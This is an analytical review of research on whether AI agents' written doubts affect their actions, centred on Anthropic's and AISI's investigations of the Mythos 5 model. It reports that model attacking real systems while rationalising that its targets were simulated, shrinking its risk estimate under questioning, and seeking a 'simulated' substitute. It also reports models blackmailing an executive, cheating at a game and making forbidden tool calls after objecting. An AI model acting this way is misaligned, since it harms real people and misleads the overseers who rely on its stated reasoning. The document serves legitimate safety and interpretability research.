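In an exchange sampled at action 81, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. The questioner pointed out that the model had said it would not take the step against a real target, and asked why it was going ahead. The model replied that the 5 had been "a lazy hedge", that the true figure was 1 to 2% or less, and that registering an account was not yet the harmful act. Its estimate fell by more than half, although the question contained no information about PyPI, certificates or any other evidence of whether the internet was real. Anthropic notes that contradictory answers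 of this kind cannot all be honest reports of what the model believes.

A hypothetical calculation shows how the lower estimate could justify continuing. Let *p* be the chance that the target is real, *H* the harm of continuing if it is, and *B* the benefit of continuing if it is not. Continuing is worthwhile only if *pH* is less than (1 − *p*)*B*, which means that *p* must be below *B*/(*B* + *H*). If the harm is fifty times the benefit, the limit is about 2%, so the model would have to stop at 5% but could continue at 1 to 2%. Nobody knows whether the model made a comparison like this. But this kind of revision biases reasoning, because the estimate was changed to fit the action instead of guiding it.

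### Editing the evidence

Anthropic used resampling to test whether the beliefs the model stated when questioned affected its actions. The researchers picked two points in the transcript. At action 58 the model was exploring the infrastructure and had done nothing harmful, and at action 67 it was about to commit to the upload. At each point they edited or inserted some output to make the environment look more real or more fake, for example by changing certificate details. They let the model continue for five turns, with another Claude model supplying the results of its commands.

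The edits changed what the model wrote but not what it did. At action 67, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88% when the evidence looked more real, and fell to almost zero when the evidence looked fake. Whichever evidence the model had seen, about 45% of the runs from action 67 went on to act outside the sandbox. From action 58, between 74% and 89% did so in all conditions. In one continuation, the model described what it had found as the real index "or a very complete simulation" and ended with "proceeding regardless".

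In most of the resampled runs with realistic evidence, the model stated the relevant doubt, but it acted as often as when it had not stated it. An observer reading its trace could have inferred a good deal about the evidence it had been shown but could hardly have predicted whether it would act.

Anthropic then asked the model, at the end of these runs, whether its actions might affect real people or systems. With realistic evidence, 17% of answers acknowledged this possibility, compared with 10% at baseline and 3% with fake-looking evidence. The error bars are wide, and those for realistic evidence and baseline overlap. The 17% is surprisingly low given how many runs had just described the target as possibly real. Pooling both starting points may explain some of the gap. Otherwise, the model seems able to write that a system might be real and, a few turns later, deny that touching it might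 affect anyone.

The original trace contains five similar remarks, in which the model responded to signs that the internet was real by noting that its next step would work either way. At action 60, for instance, it observed that a service worked fully, whether simulated or real, and moved on. An engineer could make the same remark innocently. Anthropic cautions that all five concerned practical questions and that the model made none of them while weighing a harmful action.

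One edit did stop the upload. The researchers added a line to the top of the latest output saying that the host was live on the public internet, "not an emulated service / not a range replica". After this, the model never continued with its original route to publishing the package, so it would not knowingly attack the real PyPI once it could no longer call PyPI a simulation. In 22% of the runs, it then looked for another way to upload the package that it could call simulated.

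In a further test, Anthropic reminded the model in a user message that only the systems named in the task were in scope, without addressing whether the situation was real. Each run started from a point close to a harmful action. Without the reminder, the model stopped in none of the runs. When the reminder was the last thing in the text, it stopped in 90%. That fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed the reminder, 45% after two turns, and 40% after three. Nothing in those turns contradicted the reminder. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects that it also shaped how the model read new evidence.

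All of these runs began from a transcript in which Mythos 5 was already heading toward an attack, so some of its later behavior may just have continued that pattern. Language models also graded the outcomes, so Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates, and the main results here are comparisons.

### Signs inside the model

If Mythos 5 doubted the simulation without writing that it did, its activations might show the doubt. Anthropic used two tools to look for such doubts. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word, such as "perhaps". A natural language autoencoder turns activations into a paragraph of English that is supposed to describe what they encode.

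When the trace called the environment simulated, its sentences contained no hedging, but the template lens found a pattern associated with words of uncertainty at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched set of other text. In 44 of 234 actions (19%) where the trace explicitly called the environment simulated, the autoencoder's descriptions included a signal that something was real. At one point the model wrote that it was on a simulated payment page, while the autoencoder described a real one.

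"Real" is ambiguous in such a description because it can mean that a page loaded and works. The 19% would also be easier to interpret alongside a rate for passages in which nobody had raised the question. Anthropic warns that autoencoders of this kind can generate made-up details, and the template lens scores only single words.

The researchers also ran the autoencoder on 2,430 answers in which the model had told a questioner that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated. In 103 of them, or 4%, the autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing out a justification for continuing in these answers, so the descriptions may only restate the text.

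Anthropic regards these results as inconclusive by themselves and as weak support for the view that the model's statements did not fully match its internal state. That assessment seems right, though it may slightly overstate the support. The results are compatible with some hidden uncertainty, but they do not show that the model privately knew the truth and wrote the opposite. Anthropic also found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading.

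### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Nearly all of this comes from the company that built the model. In September, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate the incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to a wider range of transcripts and to employees, who were free to share confidential information. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but it dealt with the use of AI in the company's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents. No findings from that investigation and no outside analysis of the published transcript seem to have come out by then.

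The closest thing to an independent check concerns the attack on an open-source project during AISI's tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of those tests. The internet access was intentional, so a false statement about the network cannot explain the model's behaviour. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that when Anthropic replayed one transcript from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

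On the same day in October, AISI published its own study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, in which Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used simulated replications of the original test. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers, though the problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5.

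The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes the experiment's design in more detail. The researchers gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. The model wrongly argued that real-looking targets were simulated, but never made a bad argument that they were real.

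Biased reasoning should produce one-sided errors, whereas a model that was merely poor at judging evidence would presumably sometimes mistake a simulation for the real thing. But one-sided errors do not show where the bias comes from. A model that has spent much of its training in simulated environments might lean towards concluding that it is in one, whether or not it has a task to finish. Mythos 5's estimate fell when a questioner challenged it, which is better evidence that having a task to finish contributed to the bias, much as a wish would. A general expectation of simulations would have been just as strong before the challenge as after it.

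### Which explanation fits?

The most charitable explanation is that Mythos 5 made an honest mistake: it believed its prompt and acted accordingly. This fits the opening of the run and the finding that the model gave up its route to PyPI when a line of output ruled out a simulation. It does not fit the other evidence very well. A model that had simply been fooled would not lower its estimate of the danger because somebody asked why it was going ahead, and it would probably act less often after writing that the target might be real.

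At the other extreme, the stated belief may have made no difference, and the model would have continued whether or not it wrote about a simulation. The unchanged rate of action in the edited runs and AISI's result both strongly support this. But if this were true, the decisive line would have had no effect either, and it reduced uploads by the original route to zero.

Anthropic's later simulations of a similar exercise leave it unclear whether the belief mattered. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. In about three-quarters of those, it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the rest it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people for bots or actors. In no run did it write that both were real and still do serious harm. The model may have needed to regard somebody or something as fake before it would act, or it may have written that they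 were fake whenever it was going to act anyway. Either explanation would produce the same pattern. The belief was also correct in these runs, because Anthropic had simulated everything.

A biased reading of the evidence explains more, including the gap between the fresh instances and the original, the retreat under questioning and the search for a simulated substitute. It doesn't explain why the model went ahead in so many runs after writing that the target might be real. Recklessness would explain that. If the model stopped only when it was nearly certain of harming somebody, evidence that raised its estimate of the risk from slight to substantial would change what it wrote but not what it did, while an outright statement that the target was real would stop it. The two faults together fit Anthropic's experiments better than either does alone.

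AISI's result is harder to explain. Its researchers told the model plainly that the target was a real person, and the attacks continued, whereas Anthropic's one line about a live host ended the upload. The two statements differed in wording, target and position. Anthropic's line was at the top of the most recent output, while AISI's correction was part of a summary of everything so far. The scope reminder also lost more than half its effect within three turns. Anthropic's line may therefore have worked partly because the model had just read it, and not only because it settled the question. Repeating the experiment with the same line a few turns earlier would help separate these two explanations.

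## Does writing down a doubt change what the agent does?

When Anthropic re-ran the Mythos 5 transcript with more realistic evidence, the model wrote many more doubts and acted about as often as before. But the researchers changed the doubts only indirectly, by changing the evidence. To measure a doubt's effect on the model's actions, they would have had to change the doubt itself and keep everything before it the same.

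### The effect of one sentence

The causal effect of a doubt *d* on an action *a* in a context *c* is

effect = P(*a* | *c*, *d*) − P(*a* | *c*, *d′*),

where *d′* is another sentence that the model might have written at that point and that does not express the doubt. A negative effect means that the doubt makes the action less likely. The effect can also be positive, for instance if the doubt leads the model to a justification that it would not otherwise have written.

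Suppose an agent about to delete a folder writes, "This may belong to another team." A researcher lets the model continue 100 times from just after that sentence, and it deletes the folder in 62 of the runs. In another 100 runs with the sentence replaced, it deletes the folder in 70. The doubt lowered the deletion rate by 8 percentage points, but the agent still deleted the folder in most of the runs that included the doubt. Anyone who reads only one of the 62 transcripts in which it did so will probably conclude that the doubt had no effect.

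Even with 200 runs, the margin of error on the difference is about 13 points either way, so the true effect could be zero. The researcher would need roughly 550 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size.

Without the re-runs, comparing transcripts that happen to contain a doubt with transcripts that don't can be badly misleading, because whatever led the model to write the doubt may also have affected the action. Macar and colleagues give an example from an experiment in which a model screened résumés. When the model wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it rejected the candidate 99% of the time, but the sentence itself had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already led to the rejection.

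### Deletion, insertion and resampling

The simplest experiment is to delete the doubt and let the model continue. But whatever prompted the doubt is still in the context, so the model may soon write it again. If the model in the folder example did this in three-quarters of the runs, and the repeated doubt had the same effect as the original, the measured effect would shrink from −8 points to −2.

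Inserting a doubt by hand has a different weakness. The inserted text may be unlike anything the model would write at that point, and the model may ignore it or contradict it in the next line. If the measured effect is zero, that shows little about the doubts the model writes itself.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used early forms of both methods. They tested a 175-billion-parameter chat model, whose reasoning averaged only four sentences, on eight multiple-choice tests. In one experiment, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer immediately. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the first model continued from there. How much the written reasoning mattered depended heavily on the task. It changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three tests of school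 science, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra word problems.

*Thought Anchors* explains that cutting off a trace and demanding an answer can also mislead us about which sentences matter. If the model needs a certain step but always writes it late, the forced answers will be poor at every earlier point, and the sentences that led to that step will appear to have no effect. The study used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten difficult maths problems, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each. For every sentence, the researchers let the model continue 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. From the second set, they counted only the runs where the new sentence differed in meaning from the original.

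Calculations ranked as the most influential sentences when the model was forced to answer, whereas resampling gave higher ranks to plans and expressions of uncertainty, such as the model's decision to go back on an earlier step. A calculation may produce the answer, but the model will often do that calculation anyway once it has chosen a plan.

The researchers also left the text in place but prevented the model from drawing on one sentence while it processed the later ones, and measured how much the later text's probabilities changed. The results correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20. Part of the reason is that resampling also captures a sentence's indirect effects, through everything the model writes afterwards, and these are most of what matters when the sentence expresses a doubt.

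The large influence that expressions of uncertainty had in maths may not extend to doubts about permission. A doubt about a calculation helps the model reach its goal, because checking the calculation may reveal an error that would have led to a wrong answer. When an agent doubts whether it is allowed to use a password, checking will not reveal any flaw in the plan as a way of finishing the task, because the password works whether or not the agent is allowed to use it.

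Macar and colleagues went further in dealing with sentences that come back. Each time the removed sentence's content returned in a re-run, they resampled from there. They called the number of rounds it took for the content to stay away the sentence's resilience. They then estimated the sentence's effect from the runs in which the content never returned. This fixes the main problem with deletion, but runs in which a doubt never returns may be unusual in other ways. For instance, the model may have moved on to drafting an email sooner, and the estimate would then include the effect of that difference too.

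### Which sentences influenced blackmail

They applied the method to a version of Anthropic's blackmail scenario, with an executive in place of the engineer. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and had the model continue each one 100 times from every sentence.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", sound most like a motive. They were also the easiest to remove and stopped reappearing after about one to four rounds. Their measured influence was tiny, 0.001 to 0.003 on a scale called KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The invented doubt about the folder would score about 0.014. By a standard inequality, an average divergence of 0.003 limits the average change in the probability of blackmail to about 4 percentage points. Plans had more influence, including the sentence in which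 the model first proposed threatening the executive with exposure.

Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival were rationalisations and did not drive the decision, though they call this a null finding and note that they did not look inside the models. The result is still a useful warning for anyone reading a trace, because if a strong stated reason for acting can have so little influence, a strong stated reason against acting may too.

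In their separate test of inserted doubts and ethical concerns, only the model's own sentences changed the outcome much. Yet in the lines immediately after the insertion, handwritten sentences led to a change of plan in 65% of cases, almost as often as the model's own (67%).

One explanation is that the model often went back to its original plan later. Another is that a change of plan may not be an improvement. In one example, the model had been considering the executive's passcode when the researchers inserted "But wait, is this really the right approach?" The model then considered how to exploit his affair. The inserted question included no reason why the approach might be wrong, so the model could respond to it by choosing a more harmful one.

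The other published examples are just as vague. They include "But I'm not sure" and "But is that ethical?", and none mentions a rule or the privacy of the executive's emails. A doubt that names the specific boundary might have a larger effect. It would at least rule out some ways of changing the plan.

### Reasoning that the model needs

A model sometimes needs to write out its reasoning to reach an output. For example, it may be unable to multiply two long numbers without writing down the intermediate results. In other cases, the model could have reached the same output without the reasoning. A researcher can tell these cases apart by removing the reasoning and checking whether the output changes.

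The tests that Lanham and colleagues used differ in how much written reasoning helped. Their model got 43% of the algebra problems right with reasoning and 28% without it. On the easiest science test, it got 96% either way. The model also depended less on its reasoning when addition problems were easier, and on seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed its answer less often than it changed a smaller model's. As models improve, more of their reasoning on a given task may therefore have no effect on their answers. On a test of logical reasoning, however, writing out the steps often changed the answer even though it improved accuracy by only one point.

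A written objection can make no difference to what an agent does, even when the agent needs the rest of its written reasoning to act. When an action is easy, the objection may well play no part in producing it. An agent that has found a password and knows the login command can write that command without reasoning first, and "Nobody authorised this" is not a step towards writing it. For a harder action, such as developing a way into a server, the agent may need pages of written reasoning, but it could develop the same attack without the sentence noting that the server is out of scope.

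This does not prove that such an objection has no effect, since it can change the odds of what the model does next, like any other text in the prompt. But removing a step the model needs has to change the output, while nothing about the task requires an objection to change it. The objection's effect depends on how the model has learned to continue after such sentences.

However, an agent may need to reason in order to hold back. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, tidy a simulated file system by moving unlocked log files into an archive without touching the locked ones. Occasionally, a background program switched a file's lock and issued a notice that did not include the new state, so the agent had to work out from the history whether the file was locked.

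When the models acted without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts and 15.2% of Qwen3.5-9B's attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked one. When they reasoned first, the rates fell to about 2% and 4%. In a separate test on saved transcripts, filler text of the same length did not help, so the content of the reasoning evidently mattered.

Losing track of the locks does not seem to explain most of the violations. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B committed 112 violations on log files. In 106 of them, its history last described the file as locked, and the file had not been switched since. Using the saved transcripts, Mouseli and Moayedi also gave both models an accurate table of every lock just before the command. Qwen3-8B still broke the rule in 32% of its attempts, compared with 49% without the table and 6% with its own reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 16%, 40% and 4%.

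Correctly stating that a file is locked is a poor substitute for reasoning from the lock to a permissible command. The same may be true of doubts. When the model writes "This server is out of scope," it states a fact about the server, but it still has to write what follows from that fact, such as "so I will leave it alone and look for another way."

### Evidence that traces steer actions

Reasoning traces can still affect what an agent does, and several experiments have redirected an agent by changing only its reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that differed in whether one file was locked, then swapped the reasoning the model had written for each. With the reasoning they had written for the locked version, neither Qwen3-8B nor Qwen3.5-9B ever moved the locked file. With the reasoning they had written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114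 cases and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. Changing the history while keeping the reasoning fixed altered the decision in at most two cases. The models acted on the trace's conclusion even when the rest of the prompt contradicted it.

The result was less consistent when a later event had switched the lock. Qwen3-8B still followed the swapped reasoning, but the swap changed little for Qwen3.5-9B.

In other experiments, agents' choices also depended on their written reasoning. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b find its way through a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. When they inserted the beginning of the reasoning trace from one decision into another and made the model choose a move, its choice followed the inserted text. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports experiments on a model that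 plans movements from images. Replacing the model's reasoning while keeping the images and instructions the same changed its decisions. To check that the model was not just copying a phrase like "turn right", the researchers also tried plausible traces that reached the opposite conclusion about direction, and the planned paths got worse.

A trace can carry the influence of something it never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each one, a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied more and more of each trace into prompts that contained no hint. The more they copied, the more often the model gave the wrong answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when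 it had seen the hint. In these cases, the hint seems to have biased many small steps, including whether the model reconsidered its answer.

These experiments are good evidence that written reasoning can affect actions. They are much weaker evidence that a single objection will, because all of them changed either a long stretch of reasoning or its conclusion. Mouseli and Moayedi also tried a smaller change, closer to adding or removing a doubt. They edited only the sentences in the trace that stated whether the file was locked. The edit affected the model's answers about the lock, but it changed the move in only one case. In a related test on notes from earlier turns, sentences about what to do reduced violations more than sentences that only stated a lock's status, and the difference was clear for Qwen3.5-9B.

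If actions follow the conclusion of a trace, an agent that writes an objection and then a decision to continue will usually continue. The Hugging Face agent that called its exploit out of scope and then wrote "We should continue" may be an example. Its trace may have strongly influenced what it did next by leading it to continue. A doubt matters most if it changes the conclusion. The blackmail experiments also suggest this, since plans had more influence than stated motives.

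*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes an agent that was trying to identify a molecule from a spectrum. Its proposed structure predicted a signal from six hydrogen atoms at a position where the experiment showed only three. The agent noted the discrepancy and submitted the structure anyway. A single case can't show whether noting the discrepancy made the agent less likely to submit that structure, but it suggests that agents can disregard their own objections even when no question of ethics or permission is involved.

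### Measuring doubts before tool calls

An agent's written reasoning does not fully determine what it does next. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) found that a model could produce substantially different tool calls after exactly the same reasoning. Some of this variation may be only in the details of a call, not in whether the agent makes one. Even so, an agent that ends its reasoning with "I will leave it alone" is more likely to hold back, but not certain to.

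Counting how often agents object and then act is easier than measuring the effect of the objection, but the count should include only objections that came before the action. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models in simulated workplaces, with prompts designed to get them to misuse sensitive records. It found 219 cases in which a model refused in words but made the forbidden tool call, even though its instructions told it to check authorisation before using any tool. The paper scored the refusal in the first message after all the tool calls had ended, so in many of these cases the model may have refused only after it had acted.

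They also define a measure closer to a stated doubt, the number of cases where a reasoning trace contains explicit language about risk and the model makes a forbidden call. This measure would still lack a comparison with the same situation without that language. Their clearest causal result comes from changing the instructions from cautious to neutral to encouraging tool use, which moved the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. Text can evidently have a large effect on tool calls, at least when it comes from the developer.

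The most direct way to test the effect of an agent's own doubts would be to resample a real run from just before each doubt appears. *Project Ariadne* (2026) proposes something similar: replacing one step of an agent's reasoning with a thought that contradicts it, then re-running the agent from there. But the replacement is artificial, so the agent may disregard it, as the blackmail models did with handwritten sentences.

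Developers of the most capable models generally do not let outsiders restart a model in the middle of its reasoning, so Gerson and Aditya resampled whole actions instead. They had OpenAI's o3 play a form of tic-tac-toe that it could win by cheating or by giving up points for hints, and re-ran the model 20 times from before and after each action. In one game, the action that most increased o3's likelihood of cheating was an attempt to read its opponent's source code. The attempt failed with an error message, so it could not have given o3 any useful information about the opponent.

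Gerson and Aditya describe their findings as preliminary, and 20 runs are too few to detect anything but a large effect. Their method also treats an action and the reasoning before it as one unit, so it can show that a step made cheating more likely but cannot isolate the effect of a doubt the model wrote in that reasoning.

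## Is the decision made before the doubt is written?

Resampling can show that a doubt left the odds of an action unchanged, but it can't show why. One possible reason is that the choice of action was fixed before the model wrote the doubt, perhaps before it began to reason. Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for such an early decision in several ways.

Take the agent that found a password while it was fixing a clinic's backups. It writes that nobody mentioned the password, and then logs in. At least three different processes could produce this transcript:

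- Early decision: the model is already set to log in when it starts to reason, and nothing it writes is likely to change that.
- Outweighed doubt: the model has no fixed course at first, and the reasons for logging in win during the reasoning.
- Late loss: the model is inclined to hold back throughout its reasoning, and the inclination disappears in the last few tokens before the tool call.

Stronger arguments in the trace might rescue an outweighed doubt, but they would do little about an early decision.

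### How a probe predicts a decision

To train a probe for the clinic agent's choice, a researcher would collect many situations in which the model has found a password, and let it run. For each situation, the researcher saves the activations at one fixed point, such as the last token before the reasoning starts, and labels them with what the model eventually did. The probe is a formula that turns the activations *h* into a probability:

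P(log in) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible. The researcher then tests the probe on situations it has not seen.

Probes are usually scored by AUROC, which is the chance that the probe gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case in which the model logged in than to a randomly chosen case in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

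A probe's high score should be compared with the score of a classifier that sees only the text of the prompt. Suppose that half of the tasks cannot be finished without the password, and that the model uses it in 90% of those tasks and 10% of the others. A probe that detects only whether the task needs the password will have an AUROC of 0.90. That is a feature of the situation that a reader of the prompt could also notice, and in one task out of ten the model does the opposite of what the probe predicts. Researchers also train probes on shuffled labels to check that the probe isn't flexible enough to fit noise.

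### How steering tests for influence

To find out whether the model uses the information that a probe detects, researchers can steer the model. They average the activations from cases where the model acted (μ₊) and from cases where it did not (μ₋), and subtract one average from the other to get a direction, *v* = μ₊ − μ₋. They then run the model on a new case and add a multiple of that direction:

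*h′* = *h* + α*v*.

If the model now logs in where it would otherwise have declined, changing the activations along this direction can change the action.

Any large disturbance might change what a model does, so researchers also need to try steering the model by a similar amount in an unrelated direction. If steering changes nothing, they need to check whether the method works. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) steered a small model towards a different answer just before it wrote one, when steering should have been most effective. None of the 400 answers changed, so they concluded that the method had not worked and drew no conclusion about the model.

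### Tool calls predicted before the reasoning

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to the decision to call a tool. It tested two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks that mix requests an available tool can handle with requests it cannot. Probes on the activations just before the first token of reasoning predicted whether the model would call a tool, with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark and above 0.95 in three. These early predictions agreed with the probe's output at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

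They then steered the models on 100 new cases for each combination and direction. At the strongest setting, pushing towards a tool call changed 62% and 53% of Qwen3-4B's decisions on the two benchmarks, and 21% and 79% of GLM-Z1-9B's. Pushing away from a tool call changed 11% to 58%. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions.

Steering could change the decision without removing the stated doubt. In one case, a user asked the model to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B responded that it could not play songs. With steering, its reasoning included the same mismatch but justified using the tool anyway, and it set the volume to 100.

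Two other language models classified how steering had altered each trace, and they agreed on 161 of the 215 cases in which steering had produced a tool call. In 108 of those 161, the steered model invented a fact or a wish of the user's to justify the call. In another 48, it acknowledged an obstacle, such as missing information, but dismissed it on weak grounds. A reader of those 48 traces would see a doubt followed by an action, with no sign that a researcher had steered the model towards it.

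Steering the model away from a tool call could produce doubts. When given a request for a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton, Qwen3-4B normally searched for one after five sentences of reasoning. When the researchers steered it away from searching, it wrote nearly three times as much, including doubts about whether the city's name needed a state after it, and ended with a request for more details. The steering may have produced both the doubts and the decision not to search, although the trace reads as if the doubts led to the decision. A doubt in a trace can therefore result from an inclination against acting, as well as cause one.

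These experiments are weaker evidence that the decision comes before the reasoning. The main results don't include a classifier that reads only the prompt, and the prompts probably reveal a lot about the decision. In one benchmark, the list of tools is sometimes empty. The other combines a collection of solvable requests with a separate collection that no available tool fits.

The push was also very strong. As the formula is written, α = 1 is enough to move the average case without a tool call to the average case with one, but the figures above come from α = 12, or 30 for GLM-Z1-9B on one benchmark. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed the direction from activations before the reasoning, but added it the whole time the model was processing the prompt and writing the reasoning trace.

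The push may therefore have worked by slightly changing the reasoning at every token, and one result suggests that it did. Pushing Qwen3-4B towards a tool call changed 62% and 53% of decisions when the model reasoned first, but only 29% and 27% when it did not. If the reasoning had only explained a choice already made, it should not have made the model so much easier to push.

### Easy questions and hard ones

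Whether a model decides early seems to depend on how much working out the decision needs. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of finding out a model's answer partway through its trace. The first used a probe that combined the activations of many tokens. The second cut the trace off and made the model answer immediately. The third had another language model read the trace so far and report any answer the text indicated. The study tested DeepSeek-R1 and the 120-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS on multiple-choice questions.

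On MMLU-Redux, a test that mostly requires recall, the probe and the forced answers often predicted the final answer from the beginning of the trace, long before the text indicated it. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference in how the accuracy of the probe and the text reader grew over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions that model's text lagged behind its activations.

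In a recall question about the phrase "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident in DeepSeek-R1's final answer from the first step. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times. But the answer can still change after the probe reaches 90%. On a question about Python, the probe's confidence rose to 90% for the answer that was correct for Python 2. At step 38 the model identified the question as being about Python 3, and both the trace and the probe switched answers.

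Moments like this, along with backtracking and reconsideration, are the nearest thing in these traces to a stated doubt. They occurred at a rate of 20 per 1,000 steps in traces where the probe stayed above 90% throughout, and 45 per 1,000 in the rest. The abstract says they occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts in belief, which is a stronger claim than these figures support. A written reconsideration is some evidence that the model was uncertain, but many appear in traces where the probe stayed above 90%. They also did not reliably come just before or after a shift in the probe's reading.

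*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found a similar split in five smaller models. Probes applied before the models wrote out their reasoning predicted answers almost perfectly on questions about anachronisms and social situations, with scores of at least 0.988. On logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning helped most, the probes scored between 0.69 and 0.88.

It is unclear which group a permission doubt belongs to. An agent that has found a password needs little reasoning to use it, which suggests that the decision could come early. But deciding whether the task permits its use could take some reasoning, if the model considers the question at all.

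### When the decision forms during the reasoning

In the closest experiment to that choice, *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), Qwen3-8B followed group conversations and decided at each moment whether an assistant should intervene or stay silent. About 13% of the moments called for an intervention. Qwen3-8B can run with or without written reasoning.

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B intervened at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning, it did so at 23.2%. So the model had a very strong default towards acting, and reasoning usually overturned it. But with reasoning, the model also missed 57.9% of the moments when it should have spoken, up from 2.6% without it.

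Mendi and Bent compared their probe with a classifier given only the text. Before the reasoning, the probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664, against 0.631 for the classifier, a difference well within the margins of error. After the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.976. Some of that rise may come from the probe detecting what the model had just written. The low early score does not seem to be due to a flaw in the probe, since a probe at the same point scored 0.997 in a version of the model trained to decide without reasoning.

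Another experiment removed part of the reasoning to see whether the decision changed. It often did, but replacing the removed text with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more decisions, so much of the effect came from disturbing the format. Compared with filler, keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions back towards those the model made with its full reasoning. This shift was modest but statistically reliable.

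This is good evidence that a decision to act or hold back can form while the model reasons, though it comes from one 8-billion-parameter model and synthetic conversations. It does not necessarily conflict with the tool-call results, because it is often obvious from a request whether a tool fits, but less obvious whether to interrupt a conversation. A text-only comparison for the tool calls would help show how much the results really disagree.

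Okcu and colleagues tracked decisions more closely in the grid world where gpt-oss-20b looks for a key and a door. They interrupted its reasoning at tens of thousands of points and made it choose one of four moves. In the first tenth of a reasoning trace, the model assigned an average probability of 0.35 to the move it eventually made, not much above chance. By the final quarter, the average was 0.92. The model's favoured move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the trace.

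In 753 decisions where the trace explicitly committed to a move, the preference had nearly always settled before that commitment, by a median of 523 tokens. A doubt written in that interval would make the question seem open, even though the preference would not change again.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also used GPT-OSS-20B. Its probe correctly predicted the agent's next action 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% of the time afterwards. The earlier figure is better than guessing among four possible moves, but it leaves most of the decision to be explained by what happens later.

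### Does an early reading mean that the model has decided?

The point where a preference settles may not be the moment of decision. It can be identified only in hindsight, as the last time the preference changed, and every sequence of changes has a last one. In a long series of fair coin tosses, the last time heads and tails are level falls in the first half as often as in the second, even though nothing at that point determines the later tosses. The grid-world agent's growing confidence suggests that its preference was more than random drift, but not that the agent could no longer change course.

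Okcu and colleagues' own experiments show that added text can still change the model's choice. They inserted a sentence saying that the model's second-favourite move was correct. Even when the model gave its eventual move a probability of at least 0.95, the sentence changed the favoured move in 62.5% of cases. A doubt would probably have had less effect, because it usually doesn't state a conclusion as this sentence did. Still, the model's preference is better described as a leaning than as a decision, since one sentence could usually reverse it.

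*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) addresses part of the hindsight problem by training a probe to detect a final answer while the trace is still being written. Using only what has come before, the probe classifies each sentence by whether the model has no guess yet, a provisional guess or its final one. Han and colleagues describe the model's commitment as sharp, whereas in the grid world it was gradual.

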